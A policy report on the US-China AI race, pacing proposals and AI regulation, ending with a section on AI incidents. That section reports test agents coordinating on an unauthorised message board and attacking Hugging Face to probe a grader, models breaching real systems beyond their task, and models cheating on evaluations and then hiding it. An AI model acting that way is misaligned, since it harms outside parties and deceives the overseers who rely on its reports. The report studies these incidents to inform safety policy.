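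In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance, 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop its own goals and even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

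A leadership that believes this has a reason not to race, but it also has a reason to fear an American intelligence explosion and could conclude that China needs its own. The essay doesn't settle which reason is stronger. It calls for international cooperation and blames unnamed countries for using export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says destroy the trust needed for joint work on military AI and risk assessment. But a country that is behind gives up little by calling for cooperation.

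### How both governments received the calls for pacing

Both governments rejected Amodei's September 12 proposal, for nearly opposite reasons. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China in AI", and wanted to keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He called the companies' concerns a hoax. In posts quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he said his administration already had tremendous power over AI companies and was using it.

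Beijing objected to being kept behind in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese firms from smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run tabloid *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

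The case for combining pacing with chip controls is that a larger lead gives American companies more time for safety work, as the Armstrong model would also predict. But combining them means asking China both to slow down and to stay behind, which may increase the suspicion that drives the security dilemma. Amodei told CBS News that the toughest dilemma in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down.

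Beijing soon took a softer line. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on September 15 the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". Chinese authorities had released a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. The ministry's description of the danger was quite close to Amodei's, though it wanted the United Nations to lead the response.

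### The talks between Trump and Xi

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

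When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", in the words of the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this promise. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

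On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing did not know whom in Washington it could talk to.

The two governments have therefore not agreed to limit how fast anyone develops AI. The incident channel could still prevent a war. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick and credible explanation over that channel might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate.

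### The missile gap and arms control

The nuclear arms race shows how badly a state can misjudge its rival. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. The United States had been ahead all along, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built a huge force of its own.

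Critics of the AI race story see a similar pattern, in which people who profit from a rivalry exaggerate it. If they are right, the error differs from the one in 1960, when Americans were wrong about what weapons the Soviet Union had. Today anyone can download and test the best Chinese open-weight models, so outsiders are more likely to be wrong about China's intentions, which satellite photographs can't show.

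The Cold War also shows that enemies can make agreements. Within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the two superpowers had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests, and in 1972 they limited their missiles. Satellites let each side count the other's launchers, so they did not need to trust each other much.

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count chips and large data centres, but better software can make the same chips far more powerful. Anyone with a copy of a model can make another, whereas a bomb needs rare material. Limits on warheads cost businesses very little, while limits on AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. It took 27 years to get from the first atomic bomb to the first limits on missiles, and most people in this debate think there is far less time for AI.

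One difference between AI and nuclear weapons should make agreement easier. Warheads do not pursue goals, so neither superpower had to fear that it would win the arms race and then lose control to its own weapons. If alignment remains unsolved, the winner of an AI race could lose control to its own systems, so each state has a selfish interest in its rival's safety research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

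In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain the race that doesn't require states to trust each other. If one state seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training and, at the extreme, bomb data centres. Since each state expects this response, none gains by bidding for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that states clarify how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

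Wang was chief executive of Scale AI at the time. Less than two months earlier, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the paper also recommends that the United States compete economically and militarily.

The threat works only if a state can tell when to carry it out. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one serving customers. The missile gap suggests that governments would sometimes see a danger that wasn't there. They could also miss a real one, particularly if AI systems were producing better successors within weeks.

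Sabotage is also a weaker punishment than nuclear retaliation. It may delay a project by months, after which the developer can restart from a copy stored elsewhere. States could respond by hiding and dispersing their data centres, which would make rivals more suspicious. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so a government might doubt that its rival would risk an attack.

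One clear advantage of the idea is that states already hack each other and need no treaty to continue. It probably works best as a brief threat that gets rivals to negotiate. As a permanent arrangement, it would need nearly the same monitoring as an arms control agreement but give the two sides much less reason to cooperate.

### Détente or endurance

Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate AI arms control now, including rules to stop other countries and groups from getting models as powerful as Mythos. He worries most that China will take control of Taiwan's chip industry, possibly without an invasion. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and dare the United States to resist.

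Soviet leaders refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China should want limits sooner because it is behind and exposed to attack. The Soviet example could also suggest that China will wait. He also bases part of his case on the "paranoid psychology" of Marxist-Leninist leaders, which is a weak basis for predicting what Xi will do. Xi's efforts to calm the chip dispute in November don't rule out a move on Taiwan, but one would not expect them from a leader about to make one.

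Jackson draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a country should keep competing but prepare for a long contest. He expects accidents with AI to become normal, so he thinks the winner will be the country that gains the most once the damage from accidents is subtracted. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country adopts advanced AI two years before its rival and gains 100 a year from it, but loses 40 a year to accidents. The rival also gains 100 a year but loses only 20. The rival's total net gain catches up eight years after the first country started and is larger from then on.

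If governments believed this, they would have less reason to hurry, and they could act on it without anyone else's agreement. But Jackson discusses futures where a country can recover from its accidents. Resilience would not help much if a single failure ended human control, or if a rival used a short lead to disarm everyone else. Ferguson's proposal targets those dangers, but it depends on a bargain that neither government has yet offered.

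*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points to some common ground in arguing that the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Preparing for accidents fits that policy well, but even defensive preparations can alarm a rival. During the Cold War, some strategists feared that a large programme of bomb shelters would look like preparation for a first strike. A country that made its power grid and banks unusually resistant to AI attacks might raise the same suspicion, unless it helped its rival protect its own.

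## What existing rules do to the incentive to race

A law can make AI companies run more tests and publish more reports without making them any less eager to be first. Governance under such a law would still be weak in the sense relevant here, because companies would benefit from rushing as much as before.

### Four things a rule can do

A rule can require information, such as a published safety plan or a report of every serious incident. It can require safety work, such as tests and audits. It can make developers pay for harm through fines or damages. Or it can limit speed by capping the growth of capabilities or forbidding a model's release until it passes a test.

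Only penalties and limits on speed directly change what a company gains by going faster. A company that must run tests still wants to finish them before its rivals do. Information can help indirectly, because Fudenberg and Koh showed that rivals find it easier to hold back together when they can see each other's progress.

Whether a fine deters a company from racing depends heavily on its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with revenue of $50 billion a year can gain $500 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model a month early. Skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the company's gain, so the company ought to wait. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's AI law, would not deter it. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue, the most that the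 European Union's AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, would be $1.5 billion. That would be enough if the company thought its chance of being fined was above a third.

Making the company pay for all the damage would also deter an early release, but only if it had the money. If it were worth $30 billion, it could lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of catastrophe would give it an expected loss of $300 million, and it would still release the model early. Liability therefore deters moderate accidents better than catastrophes, which no company could pay for.

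| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main function | Does it make haste less profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Safety effort | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Information | Barely |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Law | Information, safety effort, power to withdraw models | Somewhat |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Information, audits, power to block models | Somewhat |
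| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Yes, for released models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety standards, liability, limits on speed | Yes |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | Makes harm costly | If it succeeds |
| Nonprofits' suit against five companies | Pending | Would stop development | If it succeeds |
| China's AI legislation | Planned | Safety standards | Too early to tell |
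| Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposal | Information, human oversight | No |

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them, the executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four layers of control:

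1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, each company has as much to gain from speeding up under the accord as it did before.

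In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves.

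The internal layers also depend on executives heeding safety warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a *New York Times* report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee could overrule such executives, but it might choose not to.

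The government has more influence than the accord suggests. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, and officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This informal power can slow a release, but companies can't easily predict when officials will use it, so it gives them little reason to plan for a slower pace.

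### Laws in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in models they use internally. It also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. But a company can change its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so a law of this kind may even encourage companies to promise less.

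New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups all three as transparency laws and argues that it is time for binding rules, although Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois also requires safety audits. The state laws require some information that a company would rather keep quiet. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to escape control can count as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. A federal draft of June 2026 left such deception out of its definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

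The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce the large-scale risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, fine the developer or have the model withdrawn from the European market. A company that rushes out an unsafe model could therefore lose European sales, which reduces the reward for rushing.

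The EU AI Act has two gaps that matter for the incentive to race. Its duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may barely cover a model that a company uses only to build the next one. A company can also release a model in the United States first and in Europe later, and keep most of the advantage of being early.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three serious AI proposals before it, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

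Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent auditors. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act requires approval before each release. The approval requirement changes the race considerably, because finishing first is worth much less if the model then fails its test. A company would still gain by finishing first with a model that passes, and by using a model internally without releasing it.

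The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that addresses speed. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability would make companies account for some of the harm they can now ignore.

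Penalties in the bills vary widely. The July version of the FRONTIER Act capped them at $1 million per violation per day, according to Representative Trahan's office (2026). In the example above, a month of one violation would cost the company at most $30 million, far less than the $500 million it gains. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the maximum fine, a month of defiance would cost $600 million, more than the company gains, so it would do better to obey.

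But the Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### How slowly laws arrive

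Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, called it "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the SAFE AI Act passed, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. That is as long as the whole takeoff lasts in Gan's scenario if companies race.

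Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has rejected calls for new AI rules, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each house. Supporters of a strong bill would need roughly 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, unless Trump changed his mind.

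Slow rulemaking also has advantages. Amodei concedes that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. A law whose limits a regulator can adjust could avoid some of this problem, though it gives officials a lot of power.

### The lawsuits

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, every developer will have to plan for the legal costs of an escaped model. But the attack did little economic damage, so the deterrent would come mostly from any penalties or court orders, and from the fear of a larger case later.

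Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a San Francisco court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). This would drastically limit the speed of development, but a judge would have to stretch consumer law to cover a question that legislators haven't settled. The nonprofits also cite the companies' own warnings about the danger, which may discourage executives from giving them.

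### China and Britain

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register it and, if it could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment before release. The assessment is largely about political content. The rules exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so China has the same gap as Europe for internal models. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that cover training could close the gap, but the agency didn't promise to limit the speed of development.

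In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill should come after international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Shared disclosure rules could eventually help countries verify a speed limit on AI development, but the compact would not set one.

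### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains why this is legally risky in the United States. A court could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing protections for joint research would cover it only partly.

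Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly making such a deal. They argue that the law doesn't allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their lead lawyer shares the companies' fear, and said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

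Several current and former competition officials think that companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* traces part of this confidence to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Competition law is therefore clearest about sharing information, which does less to stop a race than coordinating pace or timing would. According to Senator Schiff's office (2026), a bill he and others introduced in July would let companies jointly delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if their only purpose is to reduce security risks and they give written notice first.

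### Whether rules protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" and that companies asking for both may be trying to keep out challengers (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argued that bad government policy was the biggest threat to start-ups. A $10 million audit, say, is trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion but could ruin one with revenue of $20 million.

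Lawmakers have mostly answered this by exempting small companies. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds would protect start-ups, but they would also exempt a reckless newcomer that had spent heavily on a dangerous model but not yet sold it.

The writer Cory Doctorow gives a different account of how industries capture their regulators. In *Regulatory Capture* (2022), he argues that a few dominant companies can agree on what to lobby for and afford the lobbying, while a hundred competing ones can't. If he is right, keeping the number of AI companies small, which Dziuda's model supports, would make them harder to regulate.

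Companies can also serve themselves by asking for weak rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block. Anthropic had publicly asked for rules like those for aircraft, so the draft is better evidence of self-interest than the company's support for regulation alone. The outline Amodei published six weeks later was tougher. It included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

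### Auditors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Karpf doubts that the companies should design their own oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid by an AI company have a reason to please it, and those who earn much less than its staff will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's accounting fraud.

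Aviation shows that a legal requirement may not be enough either. In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to Airbus's new A320neo, so it updated its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the result, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to downplay new software that could push the plane's nose toward the ground. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

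The House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) blamed both the financial pressure to compete with Airbus and the FAA's reliance on Boeing. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had sometimes felt undue pressure. The accord doesn't give its auditors even the legal duty to a regulator that those employees had.

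The SAFE AI Act would avoid part of this problem by having the government test models itself. The government would then need staff who understand frontier models as well as the companies do, and the companies pay far more. The FAA delegated work partly because it had too few experts. Even so, flying is extremely safe. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion and gave other manufacturers a strong reason to be careful. AI regulators may not get to learn from a catastrophe in the same way.

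### Oil tankers and foreign rivals

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Shipping offers a partial answer. A tanker with two hulls is less likely to spill oil if it runs aground, but it costs more to build, so an owner who bought one voluntarily risked losing business to cheaper ships. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring double hulls on new tankers and phasing out single hulls by 2015. The law covered both foreign and American ships entering American ports, so it didn't give foreign owners an advantage there. Two years later, the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule for the rest of the world.

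*The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) found that double hulls reduced the average size of spills in tanker accidents by 62%. Large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s and about two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organization that tanker owners fund. The first drop came before the law requiring double hulls, so the law doesn't explain the whole decline, but it did stop owners from competing by leaving out the second hull.

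A country with a large market can do something similar with AI by applying its rules to foreign companies that sell there. The EU already does this with American and Chinese companies that sell models in its market, and the MONITOR Act's approval requirement could work the same way in the United States. This protects domestic companies from less careful foreign competitors in their home market, though such rules are hard to enforce against open-weight models.

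The comparison fails when the prize is military power or automated research, because a developer can pursue those without selling anything abroad. An American limit on training would not bind a laboratory in China, and a disaster there could still reach the United States. Without an agreement between the two countries, the American lead determines how long a strict limit could last before a Chinese developer caught up. The flexible limits in the SAFE AI Act suit this situation better than a fixed cap, since the regulator could tighten them when the lead was large and relax them when it shrank. However, this would give companies a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

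## How haste could turn unsolved alignment into disaster

If developers knew how to align AI reliably, a race to build it would mostly waste money on duplicated research, as patent races do. Speed is dangerous when a new system may have faults that developers can't yet detect or remove, because they need time to find them before the system can do serious harm. Developers in a hurry may lose that time by testing less, training models on flawed tasks that reward cheating, giving AI agents important internal work before understanding them, or letting AI build its successors so quickly that nobody can correct one model before the next arrives.

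### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

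The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had found a way to cheat, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automatic grader to examine how they got their answers and disqualify them. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

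In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Among those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some refused and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the grader. The exact figures are uncertain because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

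### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

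Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, an older model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. The newest of the three models involved stopped on its own once it had evidence that its target was real.

Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, still attributed the incidents to operational security but also identified two alignment problems. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it continue, and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

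Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an outside organisation during a test. According to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, Irregular said that the cause was exactly the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Because Anthropic and Meta had relied on the same supplier, the two incidents aren't independent evidence about how carefully each company works.

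### Less time to test

Rare faults take a lot of testing to find. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The six runs Anthropic found amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have only a 35% chance of revealing the problem, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. The rate depends heavily on the test environment, so these figures only illustrate the scale of testing needed.

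A company can run many tests at once, so it may be limited more by the number of people who can study the results than by the time needed to run the tests. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed it until July. Running more tests also won't reveal a fault that stays hidden because the model can detect that it is being tested. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes ways people could become less able to oversee AI.

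### Training that rewards cheating

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an example of how training can teach a model to cheat. OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program by comparing its version's output with that of a hidden original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made it more likely to try something similar. Such cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

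OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says it has so many tasks that it is hard to ensure a model can solve each one as intended. Faulty tasks also cause problems in tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking tasks is slow and doesn't raise a model's scores, so a company in a hurry has a reason to do less of it.

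AISI tested five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated. The cheating rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

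Stronger models didn't cheat more often in that study, and AISI attributed the differences largely to how the companies had trained their models. This suggests that careful training can reduce cheating without making a model weaker, but a developer in a hurry may train less carefully.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a later, less reassuring AISI study, in which Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning more often than less capable Anthropic models. When researchers edited the model's progress notes to say that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often. In some cases it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Anthropic's newest model had stopped in a similar situation, but that was a single run, so it is weak evidence that the problem is going away.

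### Agents at work inside the companies

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. It had left off many of the safeguards its customers get, partly to measure what the model could do without them. In later experiments, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made models over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test. OpenAI also had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

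Companies now rely on such agents for much of their research. AISI cited the companies' own figures in a November 30 letter to the British prime minister, which the Russian edition of *Inc.* described. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

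Nobody can carefully check six days of work in one day. A company could limit its AI agents to the amount of work its staff can check, but it would lose much of the agents' labour while its rivals did not. Customers would not see this risk, because AI companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release.

### Less time for each correction

AISI thinks automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI says it doesn't know when or by how much progress will accelerate. Shortages of chips or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

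The attack on Hugging Face shows how long a correction can take. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training. OpenAI didn't connect its agents' activity with the attack until July 20, 69 days later. In the meantime, it trained the model that led the attack, and the training reinforced the habit of communicating without permission. If a company started a new generation of models every month, two more could begin training during such a delay.

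*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop it. The gap widens whenever AI's abilities grow faster than that capacity. The paper acknowledges that the two can't be measured in the same unit, and that a widening gap can still leave a safe margin. AI might also increase people's capacity for control by automating safety research, but a model that cheats on other tasks may cheat on this research too, and the results are often hard to check.

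### Whether haste caused the incidents

None of the published investigations lists competition as a cause. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account is the main evidence on causes, and the company has little reason to say it was rushing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation would have to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

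OpenAI's technical report does show that the company had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server.
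- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and a new message board appeared the next day.

Resuming the tests after two days looks hasty and is the best evidence that speed contributed to the attack. But staff may have thought they had fixed the problem. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the report mentions no deadline or rival launch that would explain the decision.

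More time alone would not have been enough. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first observation and the attack, and a longer halt in July would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the agents were doing. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner similarly argues that pacing in general means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is.

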